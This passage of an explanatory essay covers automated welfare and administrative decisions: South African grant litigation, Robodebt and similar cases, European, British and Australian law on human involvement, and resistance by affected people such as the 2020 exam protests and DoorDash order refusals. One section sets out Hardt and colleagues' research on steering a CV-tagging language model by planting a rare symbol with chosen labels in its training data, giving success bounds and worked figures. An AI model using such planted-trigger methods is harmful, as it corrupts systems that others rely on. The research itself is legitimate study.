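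In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. It ordered the government to accept applications in person and ruled that gifts and one-off payments were not income. According to the law firm Fasken's *Breaking barriers* (2025), it also required the government to let people present new evidence when they appeal. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that won the case, adds in *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) that the court found the checks were designed to exclude eligible people. If that finding stands, the wrongful refusals were at least partly deliberate.

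The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, its lawyers said about 15 million people were on the system and deciding their cases by hand would cause "administrative paralysis". Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the lawyers admitted outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said applicants could appeal and have the information corrected. The Treasury put the cost of a larger grant and a higher income limit at up to R139 billion a year. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office.

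The argument about numbers is a good reason to automate routine checks, but a weaker reason to refuse to consider new evidence. Staff would need to look only at disputed cases, though there could be millions of those too. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not given judgment by 25 November 2026. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which was by then R370 a month.

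### Software, harsh rules and managers

It helps to ask of each case whether the harm would have happened if clerks had followed the same instructions on paper.

| Case | What the software added | What the rules added | What people in charge added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | No step for the new choice, and programming errors | Four weeks without payment | No new procedures, and a slow response to legal warnings |
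| Robodebt | Demands on a huge scale | Very little, since the law required real fortnightly income | The decision to average, against legal advice |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk scores that used nationality | Full repayment, as officials and courts read the law | Pursuit of whole groups, and a disregarded memo |
| *Johnson* | Automatic use of fixed dates | The fixed dates themselves | Refusal to make an exception |
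| South African grant | Bank checks that could not tell income from other deposits | Online-only applications, a low income limit and no new evidence on appeal | A defence based on cost and scale |

Clerks applying the same regulations would have caused nearly all of the harm in *Johnson*. They would have caused much of the harm in South Africa too, though a clerk at a counter might have heard about the neighbour's medicine. In the Australian cancellations, replacing the software with people would have helped little without new instructions. Robodebt depended most on automation, because no office could have sent out so many demands if staff had needed to check each one.

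In all five cases, somebody could see that something was wrong long before it stopped, including the government's own lawyers in Robodebt and the Dutch scandal. This suggests that agencies lack people with the power to act on warnings more than they lack people who notice problems. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because investigators who know the outcome look for early warnings and usually find some. Nobody holds an inquiry when an official raises a concern and a manager promptly fixes the software, so we don't know how many warnings agencies act on or how many are mistaken.

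Inquiries are also weak evidence of how often automated systems fail, since they are held only after a failure. The Dutch tax authority and Services Australia made millions of other decisions that no committee examined. Some of those may have been wrong too, especially where few people were affected or no organisation took up their case. Johnson had lawyers and the South African applicants had the support of a research institute, but someone who loses £126 because of an unusual payday may never find out why.

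Investigators also depend on what agencies tell them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined Robodebt in 2017 but did not stop it. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. The departments had not disclosed the 2014 legal advice when it would have been most useful.

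## What the law requires: bans, human involvement and the duty to consider the case

Inquiries and courts usually examine a faulty system after it has harmed people. Lawmakers have also tried to decide in advance when a person must take part in a decision. Germany and Finland forbid full automation of certain official decisions, while EU and British data protection law gives the person affected a right to human involvement. Judges in Britain and Australia rely on the older duty of anyone with discretion to consider the case in front of them.

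A hypothetical case shows where each approach would involve a person. A man loses his job and has 30 days to claim a payment. He claims on day 41, because a population register had wrongly listed him as dead and he could not log in to the agency's website until the registry corrected the mistake. By statute, the agency "may accept a late claim for good reason". Its software recognises three reasons: illness, a death in the family and a fault in the website. None applies, because the website was working as designed, so the software compares the date of the claim with the deadline and refuses the claim.

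### Keeping software away from choices

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither "Ermessen" nor "Beurteilungsspielraum" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Ermessen is a choice about what to do once the facts are clear, which the word "may" usually signals. Beurteilungsspielraum is a rarer freedom to judge whether the facts fit a vague term, for example whether an exam answer deserves a pass. Courts do not fully re-examine such judgements.

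The law on Germany's broadcasting fee, reproduced in Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, gives regional broadcasters the required permission to send fully automated notices, again on the condition that they have no choice to make. They rarely have a choice, because nearly every household owes the same amount.

A lawyer can apply the German test by reading the statute alone. In the invented case, the words "may accept" give the agency discretion (Ermessen), so an official would have to decide every late claim.

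However, the ban is narrower than it seems. German courts assume that most vague terms have one correct meaning, which they can check for themselves, so these terms create no Beurteilungsspielraum. For example, Germany's own rule on missed deadlines, section 32 of the same Act, requires an authority to excuse anyone who missed a statutory deadline through no fault of their own. The authority has no choice about the result, so section 35a would not prevent software from making the decision, although someone still has to judge whether the person was at fault.

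Section 24 would help him more. An authority that automates decisions must take account of facts a person reports if they matter to the individual case and the automated procedure would not have found them. Ludwigs and Velling explain in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that legislators added this rule to clarify that the ordinary duty to investigate also covers automated procedures. The rule would be of little use if the online form had no space for such facts.

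German social benefits come under a separate code with a looser test. An agency may fully automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Some German legal scholars favour a similar reading of section 35a, which would let software exercise discretion in standard cases but not where special circumstances may matter. Officials would then have fewer routine files to handle. But someone would still have to recognise the special circumstances, and software programmed to recognise only three excuses will treat a person with a different one as having none.

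Finland's general rule on automation depends on what the individual case contains. Chapter 8 b of its Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 May 2023, and according to Finnish Customs, agencies already using automation had until the end of October 2024 to adapt. Under section 53e, as the state employment portal Työmarkkinatori summarises it, an authority may automate a matter that includes nothing "requiring case-by-case consideration". An authority can therefore automate a simple case even if the statute it applies is full of vague terms. Software may also finish a case after an official has assessed the parts that needed consideration.

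An agency must decide in advance which circumstances need a person, and its staff write the rules the software follows. Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, does not use AI that learns to make automated decisions. Finland's Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) sends cases that don't meet the conditions for automation to a person, according to its *Automated decision-making*. The centre also makes a formal decision on each use of automation, giving the legal grounds.

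If the form lets the man listed as dead describe his reason in his own words, and the agency treats any such explanation as needing consideration, an official will see his claim before anyone refuses it. If he can only tick one of the three reasons or "none", nothing in the file appears to need a person's attention, and he would have to ask for a review of the refusal. In some fields, even the review may not reach a person. Finnish Customs has begun automating some reviews, though it does not automate sanctions.

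Finland's section 53e lets a computer finish a case only if nothing else needs consideration. Australia's benefit cancellations would also have broken this rule, because Australian law still required someone to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the automation and protects the person's interests. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorising law sets the safeguards, so a benefit claimant's position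 depends heavily on national law. Finnish Customs presents Finland's statute as a legal basis for automating decisions despite the GDPR's prohibition.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole in the article, because an organisation can have a clerk confirm whatever the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a poor score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to lend.

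The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either organisation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA would not have to say. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

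Suppose the agency's software only recommends refusing the late claim, and a clerk confirms nearly every recommendation. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the man can argue that the software made the decision. The Court did not define "strongly". The override rate alone would not settle whether the software made the decision, because staff can also steer a result through the answers they enter, as some Polish counsellors did.

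Cases with no human involvement are easier to judge. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a fine under Article 22 that also covered poor information about profiling. Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without human review from 2018 to 2022, and that the company has appealed. A driver wrongly blocked in 2018 waited eight years for this ruling, which suggests that enforcing the right through a regulator can be slow.

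### Britain's right of challenge

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the change to 5 February 2026.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a shift "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, remain more tightly limited. A claimant who was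 late because of illness may therefore have stronger protection than one whom a registry wrongly listed as dead.

The ICO published its draft interpretation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation on 31 March 2026. Leiu reports that human involvement must be active, not a "token gesture". The law firm Stevens & Bolton adds that, in the ICO's view, a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the system and the ability to override it.

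By that standard, a clerk who can only click "confirm" does not count as human involvement. The agency would have to treat the refusal as fully automated and offer the man the safeguards. But if a clerk with real authority reads the file and refuses, the safeguards do not apply, because they cover only solely automated decisions. The man would have to use the agency's ordinary appeal. British law thus guarantees that one person with the power to decide will consider his case, either before the refusal or after he objects.

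The agency's choice between these makes a practical difference. If a person becomes involved only after a refusal, the man has no money while he waits, and a claimant who does not know that a refusal can be challenged may never reach a person at all.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and those who supply and use them. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the supplier of a "high-risk" system must design it so that human overseers can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

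These articles do not require a person to consider each case. The Act requires this only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately verify a match from such a system before anyone acts on it. For a benefit system, one official watching thousands of decisions might be enough, provided that official could step in.

The rules also leave organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for focusing on suppliers and not adequately addressing the design and working conditions that lead people to over-rely on software. A supplier can warn overseers about automation bias but cannot reduce their caseload. The user's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover workload, though the text does not mention it.

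The European Commission's text of Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them. The agency could comply by telling the man that he was eleven days late and that the system had found no accepted reason. That would show him what to argue about, but the article does not require anyone to reconsider the decision.

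Few of these protections are available yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as assessing eligibility for public benefits. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so formally it has applied since August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then.

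The Act may not apply to the man's agency. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and the agency's software compares two dates and checks a list of three excuses. The Act probably would apply if the agency used a language model to read explanations and recommend decisions. The oversight rules therefore don't cover the simplest software, even though it is the least able to detect an unusual excuse.

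### The duty to listen

In general administrative law, an official with discretion must not "fetter" it by applying a policy so rigidly that no argument could change the outcome. The leading British case, *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), concerned a government policy of refusing grants for new equipment when each item cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it received no grant for them.

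The House of Lords let the refusal stand because officials had considered the company's arguments. Lord Reid, one of the judges, accepted that a large authority facing many similar applications will develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". He held that there is no objection to this if the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

The duty to consider the case allows software to apply a policy to ordinary cases. The agency can keep its list of three excuses and let the program sort late claims by it, but it acts unlawfully if nobody can accept a fourth excuse. The duty therefore requires a person only when a claimant raises something new. This handles gaps in the policy better than a test fixed in advance, because the claimant, who knows about the faulty register, can point out the gap.

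An official can listen carefully, as the duty requires, and still refuse. To enforce the duty, the man might have to ask a court for judicial review, which can cost far more than the payment is worth. If he wins, the court will normally send the claim back for a fresh decision. The duty does not arise if the statute gives the agency no discretion.

The closest Australian authority on whether software can exercise a discretion is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed the tax office a large sum, including interest. An officer entered details into a template system, which produced a letter offering to accept about $839,000 by a set date, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge". Pintarich paid, believing that the office had waived the rest of the interest. The office later demanded that interest, explaining that nobody had decided to waive anything.

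Two of the three Federal Court judges who heard the appeal agreed with the office. In their view, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and here there was only the letter. The third, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to develop along with technology, since automated systems increasingly produce outcomes without anyone first reaching a conclusion.

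On the majority's view, an agency may be able to disown a favourable letter that someone has relied on, and a person who receives an unfavourable letter may have no "decision" to challenge. Australian social security law avoids the second problem by treating a computer's output as the decision of the responsible departmental secretary. The man could therefore appeal against the refusal. But attributing the result to the secretary does not show that anyone considered whether the man had a good reason.

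In 2004, Australia's Administrative Review Council, then a government advisory body, recommended that expert systems should not automate the exercise of discretion. In guidance updated in March 2025, the Commonwealth Ombudsman advised agencies to take particular care with discretionary decisions, because coded criteria can stop anyone from weighing a person's circumstances. This advice is less absolute than a ban and leaves room for software that gathers facts or grants straightforward claims. An agency that ignores it breaks the law only if it also breaches a statute or a legal principle such as the rule against fettering discretion.

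### When the statute leaves no choice

Now suppose the legislature changes the invented statute, so that the agency "must refuse" every claim made after 30 days.

| Legal approach | "May accept a late claim for good reason" | "Must refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | An official decides every late claim | Software may refuse if another law permits automation |
| Finland, section 53e | An official decides if the file contains a reason to weigh | Software may refuse, and the man can seek a review |
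| GDPR and UK law | A person with authority looks at the claim, often after he objects | A person can correct a wrong date but cannot excuse the delay |
| AI Act, where it applies | An overseer can override the system | An overseer can override it only to apply the rule correctly |
| Rule against fettering | Someone must listen to a new reason | There is no discretion to exercise |

Under the stricter statute, most of these protections still formally exist but can no longer help the claimant. Even a competent, well-trained and sympathetic reviewer may have no lawful way to pay him. The claimant would have to challenge the rule itself, as the four mothers did over their paydays, or rely on a separate provision for hardship or missed deadlines.

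The table also shows a weakness in bans on automating choices. Such a ban gives a government that wants cheap automation a reason to remove the choice from the statute. Denmark has moved in that direction by asking drafters for "objective" criteria that computers can apply. A legislature may have good reasons to do this, since fixed rules are predictable and leave less room for favouritism. But claimants with unforeseen excuses then lose both the official's attention and the official's power to act on what they say.

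### Whether a person would decide any better

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, examines four concerns that might justify a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the chance to take part and receive reasons, individual treatment, and wider harm to society. Huq finds that none supports such a right. Huq argues that machines can be more accurate than people across a population. Human officials often allow little participation, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as software. People also rely on generalisations, so their decisions are not necessarily more individual. Huq thinks wider harm to society does not justify a right for each person.

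Huq would instead give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a tool is calibrated if its probabilities match events, so that about 20 of every 100 people it rates at 20% do what it predicted. Huq's proposal is broader and would also use the tool's design and testing to address discrimination, privacy and unfair procedure. Correcting the tool helps everyone it assesses, while a right to human review may mainly help people with the time and confidence to ask for it. Evidence that reviewers often miss errors, or introduce their own, supports this part of the argument.

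But Huq is mainly concerned with software that makes predictions. Deciding whether a false entry in a register excuses a late claim does not involve a prediction, so testing the software against later events would not show whether its decision was correct.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to judgement. An official who refuses the man's claim, unlike software, could one day lose a job and miss a deadline. This is a reason to have a human decide even where software makes fewer mistakes, though someone who badly needs the money might reasonably prefer the software.

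A hypothetical example shows how much of the disagreement depends on which cases go to a person. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 late claims a year. In 200 of them, the claimant gives a reason nobody foresaw, and half of those reasons are good. Software wrongly decides 1% of the 9,800 ordinary claims and refuses all 200 unusual ones. Officials wrongly decide 4% of the ordinary claims and 25% of the unusual ones.

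| Who decides | Mistakes in ordinary claims | Mistakes in unusual claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 98 | 100 | 198 |
| Officials decide everything | 392 | 50 | 442 |
| Software decides ordinary claims and officials the unusual ones | 98 | 50 | 148 |

On these figures, Huq is right that giving everyone a human decision would make the results worse overall. Yet abolishing human decisions would double the mistakes among people with unforeseen reasons. The mixed arrangement does best, but only if the agency can find the 200 claims. It could ask every late claimant for an explanation in their own words and have someone, or perhaps a language model, pick out the explanations that fit no listed reason. If the selection missed half of the good unusual reasons, that alone would cause at least 50 mistakes, apart from any that officials made in the cases they reviewed.

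## Direct action by the people affected: refusal, protest and coordination

When a statute says the agency "must refuse", a claimant can get a hearing from a human reviewer and still get no money. Some people in that position stop asking and try to change the outcome themselves. Automation may leave them no official to pressure, but many automated systems depend on labour or data from the people they affect, who can sometimes withhold or alter it.

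The simplest direct action is to refuse to take part. Drivers can turn down jobs, and users can stop supplying a platform with data, which researchers call a data strike. Refusal puts pressure only on institutions that need what people are withholding. A delivery company needs drivers, but a benefit office spends less when claimants stay away.

People can also keep using a system but change the data it receives. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) mention social media users who share a screenshot of a harmful post instead of the post itself, so that the ranking software does not promote it. They also mention people who built bots to influence navigation apps that rely on users' reports. Inventing traffic is deceptive in a way that sharing a screenshot is not. The man whom a register wrongly listed as dead could have got past the agency's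 software by ticking "illness", but that would have meant lying to a benefit office.

One driver or one user seldom affects a large platform, so both methods usually require people to coordinate. Public protest instead puts pressure on ministers. It can make a system harder for them to keep than to withdraw, even though protesters cannot change the records in a ministry's database.

### England's exam grades in 2020

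In spring 2020 the British government cancelled England's school exams because of the pandemic. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed the exam regulator, Ofqual, to decide how to calculate grades and to develop an appeal process, according to a UK Parliament hearing transcript. Ofqual's formula relied heavily on how earlier pupils at the same school had done and on how teachers ranked the current ones. It could therefore give an outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results a grade that Ofqual would hardly have defended after reading the pupil's work.

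A committee of MPs warned in July that the system might be unfair to disadvantaged pupils and that not everyone could use the appeal process, as AOL's *Timeline* (2020) recounts. The government went ahead, and the system then collapsed within a week:

- **Tuesday 11 August:** Scotland dropped its own standardised grades.
- **Thursday 13 August:** Pupils in England received their A-level results, which determine university entrance. The formula had lowered close to 40% of grades from what teachers had predicted, more than 200,000 results in all, as CNN (2020) reported.
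- **Saturday 15 August:** Williamson insisted there would be "No U-turn, no change". According to Schools Week, Ofqual published guidance that day on using mock exam grades in appeals, then withdrew it within hours.
- **Monday 17 August:** After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the formula. Pupils received the grades their teachers had predicted, both for A-levels and for GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16.

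The protests were only part of the pressure on ministers. Scotland had reversed its policy before English pupils saw their results, which made it harder for ministers in London to argue that they had no alternative. Isle of Wight Radio reported growing fury among pupils and governing-party MPs. Williamson gave a different reason for the change. He said the formula had produced more serious inconsistencies "than can be resolved through an appeals process", as quoted in Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Ministers had heard about the risk of unfairness in July, but they changed course only when angry pupils and their own MPs made the policy difficult to defend. Nobody can say how long the formula would have lasted without the protests.

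The pupils also had advantages that most people in dispute with an automated system lack. Pupils in every constituency received their results on the same morning and could compare them. University places depended on a quick answer. The government had a replacement ready, because teachers had already submitted their predictions. By contrast, the Australian agencies unlawfully cancelled benefits one person at a time, and few of those affected could have known about the others.

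The reversal did not make the grades fair to everyone. A pupil whose teacher had predicted cautiously gained little from it and then competed for university places with pupils whose teachers had been generous. In evidence to MPs, Ofqual maintained that standardisation had improved fairness, though not to a level people found acceptable. In a written statement in September, the chair of Ofqual (2020) apologised for the distress to students and parents, and for the summer's effects on teachers, colleges and universities.

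### Drivers who refuse cheap orders

DoorDash, an American food delivery platform, treats its drivers as independent contractors who may reject any order. In October 2019 two drivers, Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow. They urged members to reject every delivery that paid less than $7, when the platform's minimum was $3 (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). *Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) explains that the platform offers a declined order to other available drivers for slightly more money. Each refusal therefore raises the pay for that order, but the driver who refuses may get no work.

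Coordinated refusal is fragile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten drivers are free. The platform offers an order to one of them at a time, in random order, starting at $3 and adding 50 cents after each refusal. If all ten hold out for $7, eight refuse and the ninth takes the order at $7. But if one of the ten accepts anything, that driver gets the order unless the platform asks them last. That driver therefore gets nine orders in ten, at an average of $5. Without the campaign, the same driver would have got one order in ten, at $3.

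The nine members have raised the outsider's pay and lost nearly all their own work. They would do better on a busy evening, when the outsider is already out on a delivery, and worse if more of the idle drivers had never heard of the campaign. Veena Dubal, a law professor who studies this kind of work, says companies pay bonuses to recruit new drivers who do not know about such tactics. In Dubal's experience, quoted in Jalopnik's *DoorDash Drivers Game The App To Get Paid More*, drivers who try to beat the algorithm are "always really disappointed in the end".

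In Vice's *Organized DoorDash Drivers' #DeclineNow Strategy Is Driving Up Their Pay*, members of #DeclineNow disagreed, saying they were significantly raising their average pay per order. The group had more than 26,000 members then and later about 40,000. But Magzter's *Gaming the Gig Economy*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, notes that there is no reliable way to measure the effect. Pay per order is also a poor measure, because a driver who refuses every order below $7 will earn more per order even if the platform never raises its offers. Drivers would need to compare their hourly earnings, including waiting time. Levy declined about 99% of offers and still found enough well-paid ones to keep busy, but tens of thousands of drivers could not all make a living from the best 1% of orders.

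DoorDash said that drivers were always free to reject orders but that coordinated refusals slowed down deliveries. To encourage drivers to accept more orders, it gave "Top Dasher" status to those who took at least 70% of offers. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported during a later strike that the app did not show the full amount of larger tips until a driver had accepted the order. The company said that many drivers would otherwise keep declining orders with low tips. By then, drivers said, the lowest basic payment had fallen from $3 to $2. This shows that the company could still cut pay, although pay might have fallen further without the campaign.

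These measures made refusal less effective for all drivers instead of punishing particular drivers for organising, so they are harder to challenge as retaliation. Contractors are in a weak position anyway, because the American law that protects employees who strike does not cover them.

The campaign put pressure on drivers too. Some objected that a single $7 minimum ignored regional differences in prices. According to Slashdot's *DoorDash Drivers Game Algorithm To Increase Pay*, moderators suspended members who questioned the minimum and called the suspension "a trip to the dungeon". Organisers had a strong reason to enforce discipline, because even one driver outside the group could undermine the refusal. Drivers who disagreed had as little say over the group's rule as over the company's.

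### Steering what a program learns

Declining an order affects its price at once. Hardt and colleagues studied a slower method, in which a group changes the data that a program learns from. Suppose a freelancing platform trains a program to read CVs and tag people with skills. The group's members add an unusual symbol to their CVs and make sure those CVs have the tag "database administrator". If the program learns to associate the symbol with the tag, it will give the tag to anyone who later uses the symbol.

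The main result is a minimum for how often this works:

S ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) / α] × [((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε)] × ξ

- **S** is the success rate, meaning the share of ordinary CVs that would get the desired tag if someone added the symbol to them.
- **α** is the group's share of all the training data.
- **ξ** is the largest share of other people's CVs that already contain the symbol.
- **Δ** measures how strongly those other CVs point to a different tag. It is at most 1.
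- **ε** measures how far the program falls short of the best possible one. It is zero for a perfect program and must be below one half.

Suppose Δ is 1, its worst case, and the program is perfect, so the middle bracket equals 1. Suppose also that the group supplies 1,000 of 100,000 CVs, and that the symbol already appears in one in a thousand of the other 99,000, or 99 CVs. Each of those 99 can at worst cancel the influence of one of the group's CVs, so the group succeeds at least 1 − 99/1,000 of the time, or about 90%.

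| Group's share of the data (α) | Other CVs with the symbol (ξ) | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 80% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

A small group can therefore have a large effect if it chooses a signal that hardly anyone else uses, but it may achieve almost nothing with a common one. A poorly trained program also helps the platform. If ε is 0.1, the 90% in the second row falls to about 88%.

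Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real CVs from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to predict up to ten computing skills from each CV. In some of the training CVs, they inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words and changed the skill label to the one they wanted the model to predict. When they added the same dash to the test CVs, the model consistently predicted that label after they had altered well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs.

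Freelancers can edit their own CVs but may not control the tags, so the researchers also tried adding the dash only to CVs that already had the desired tag. The group then needed the dash in about 10% of those CVs, or 1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill. Even then, the model usually added the desired skill to its list but did not consistently rank it first.

This kind of action works only on a system that learns from data supplied by the people it affects. England's pupils supplied no data that could have changed Ofqual's formula. Software that compares a claim date with a deadline will produce the same result however many claimants coordinate. The method suits platforms that frequently retrain their programs on users' data, but the theory doesn't account for a company deliberately responding. For example, a company that notices the dash can delete it from every CV before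 training.

### Free riders, mistakes and rival groups

Someone still has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt an older economic argument to show when joining is worthwhile. Let c be what a person loses by joining, measured on the same scale as success, and let γ be the share of the benefit that people get without joining. A self-interested person joins only if the group's success exceeds c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and people who don't join get half the benefit, the group must succeed more than 40% of the time. If they get nine-tenths of the benefit, the threshold is 200%, which no group can reach, so nobody joins out of self-interest. A group that passes the threshold can keep growing by itself, but until then someone has to bear the loss from joining.

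Research from 2025 and 2026 has found more obstacles. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that when members carry out the plan imperfectly, mistakes in the labels matter more than other mistakes. Hardt and colleagues' formula shows why. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 members forget the symbol. The guarantee falls from 90% to 88%, because the 99 opposing CVs are now set against 800 instead of 1,000. But if those 200 use the symbol with the wrong label, they join the other side, and the guarantee falls to 63% because 299 CVs oppose 800. *Sync or Sink* concludes that organisers may sometimes do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people.

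Other groups may also be trying to influence the same program. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) presents the first theory of this situation and finds that the result depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree. For example, two groups that chose the same symbol for different skills would undermine each other. Because organisers may not know what other groups are planning, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees that a group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others.

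A platform that adopts differential privacy to protect its users could also make them less able to act together. Engineers using this technique limit the influence of each person's data and add random noise during training, so that outsiders cannot work out whose data the program used. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) finds that this also limits a group's influence over the program.

### When nobody can break the rule

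DoorDash drivers could refuse orders because the app had a button for it, but some technology leaves people no such choice. In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?* (2006), the British legal scholar Roger Brownsword compares two imaginary communities. Officials on the "East coast" make rules and citizens decide whether to obey them, while officials on the "West coast" design the surroundings so that nobody can do wrong. Brownsword quotes the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig on computer code that enforces a rule completely: "In the well implemented system, there is no civil disobedience."

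Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law in order to change it. Under what Brownsword calls "East coast" regulation, which relies on legal rules, people can shape their community by taking part in making the rules and then by choosing whether to follow them. "West coast" regulation, which relies on technology, offers neither opportunity. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) argues that regulators have a duty to protect the conditions in which people can act morally, including the ability to choose to do the right thing.

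Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, argues that breaking a rule can lead to a change in the law, because when the authorities take the person to court, a judge considers whether the rule is valid or should apply. If software prevents the breach, the case never starts. Custers gives the example of a man caught on camera speeding to the hospital because his wife is about to give birth. A court can cancel the fine. If the car had been unable to exceed the limit, the couple would have arrived later and no judge would have considered the case.

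The same difference arises with contracts. A customer can cross out an unfair clause in a paper contract before signing it, but online the customer must accept everything or leave. Custers also points out that people subjected to racial segregation in South Africa and the United States often had to resist the law before anyone would negotiate with them. If software had assigned the seats on a segregated bus and locked the others, passengers could not have protested by sitting in seats forbidden to them.

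People can still break the rules under most of the software that benefit agencies use. A job seeker can miss an appointment, but the penalty follows automatically, as with the speed camera, and the person then has a decision to challenge. The argument about impossible disobedience applies more directly to an online form that blocks late claims, because the claimant cannot submit the claim and may receive no formal refusal. Letting people submit claims that the software will reject would at least give them a decision to appeal against.

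### The case for reliable enforcement

The freedom to break a rule can seriously harm other people. Brownsword's essay begins with Alex, the violent teenager in the novel *A Clockwork Orange*, whom doctors condition so that he can no longer choose to do wrong. The library users whom Alex's gang beats up gain little from his freedom to choose better. Brownsword is uneasy about the conditioning but accepts that potential victims have a claim to basic safety, since "Before there can be a moral life, there has to be life."

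As a compromise, Brownsword considers using technology to prevent only the most serious harms, where the community sees no real room for debate about whether the act is wrong. People could still commit minor offences. Brownsword reaches no firm conclusion, and someone would still have to decide which rules are beyond debate. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, also weighs the benefits of prevention against its drawbacks, including its effects on a potential offender's autonomy and privacy, and considers victims' interests separately.

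Reliable enforcement can also be fairer. When police stop only some speeding drivers, officers choose whom to stop, so who escapes may not be a matter of luck. Custers reports that supporters of a ban on traffic cameras in Iowa thought drivers should have "a sporting chance" of getting away with an offence, but drivers whom the police watch more closely have a smaller chance.

Custers accepts that strong enforcement is not bad in itself, but worries that lawmakers will miss signs that a rule has become unfair. Custers compares breaches of the law with genetic mutations, which are mostly harmful but give a species the variation it needs to adapt. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed a number of them. The comparison supports keeping some way for rules to change, but not necessarily by breaking them, since a legislature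 can also learn from complaints, trials of a new rule, or experience abroad.

People can bring test cases without breaking any rule. The four British mothers did so over their paydays, and two organisations did so over South Africa's online grant. England's pupils did not need a court. However, breaking a law and suing suit different people. When someone breaks a law, the state brings the case and the defendant gets a hearing but risks punishment. Someone who challenges a benefit rule has to start the case, usually with a lawyer's help, and may go without the money until it ends. Automatic prevention removes the chance to break the law and get a hearing, so the people who lose most are those who could never have afforded to sue.

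### Who can afford it and who else pays

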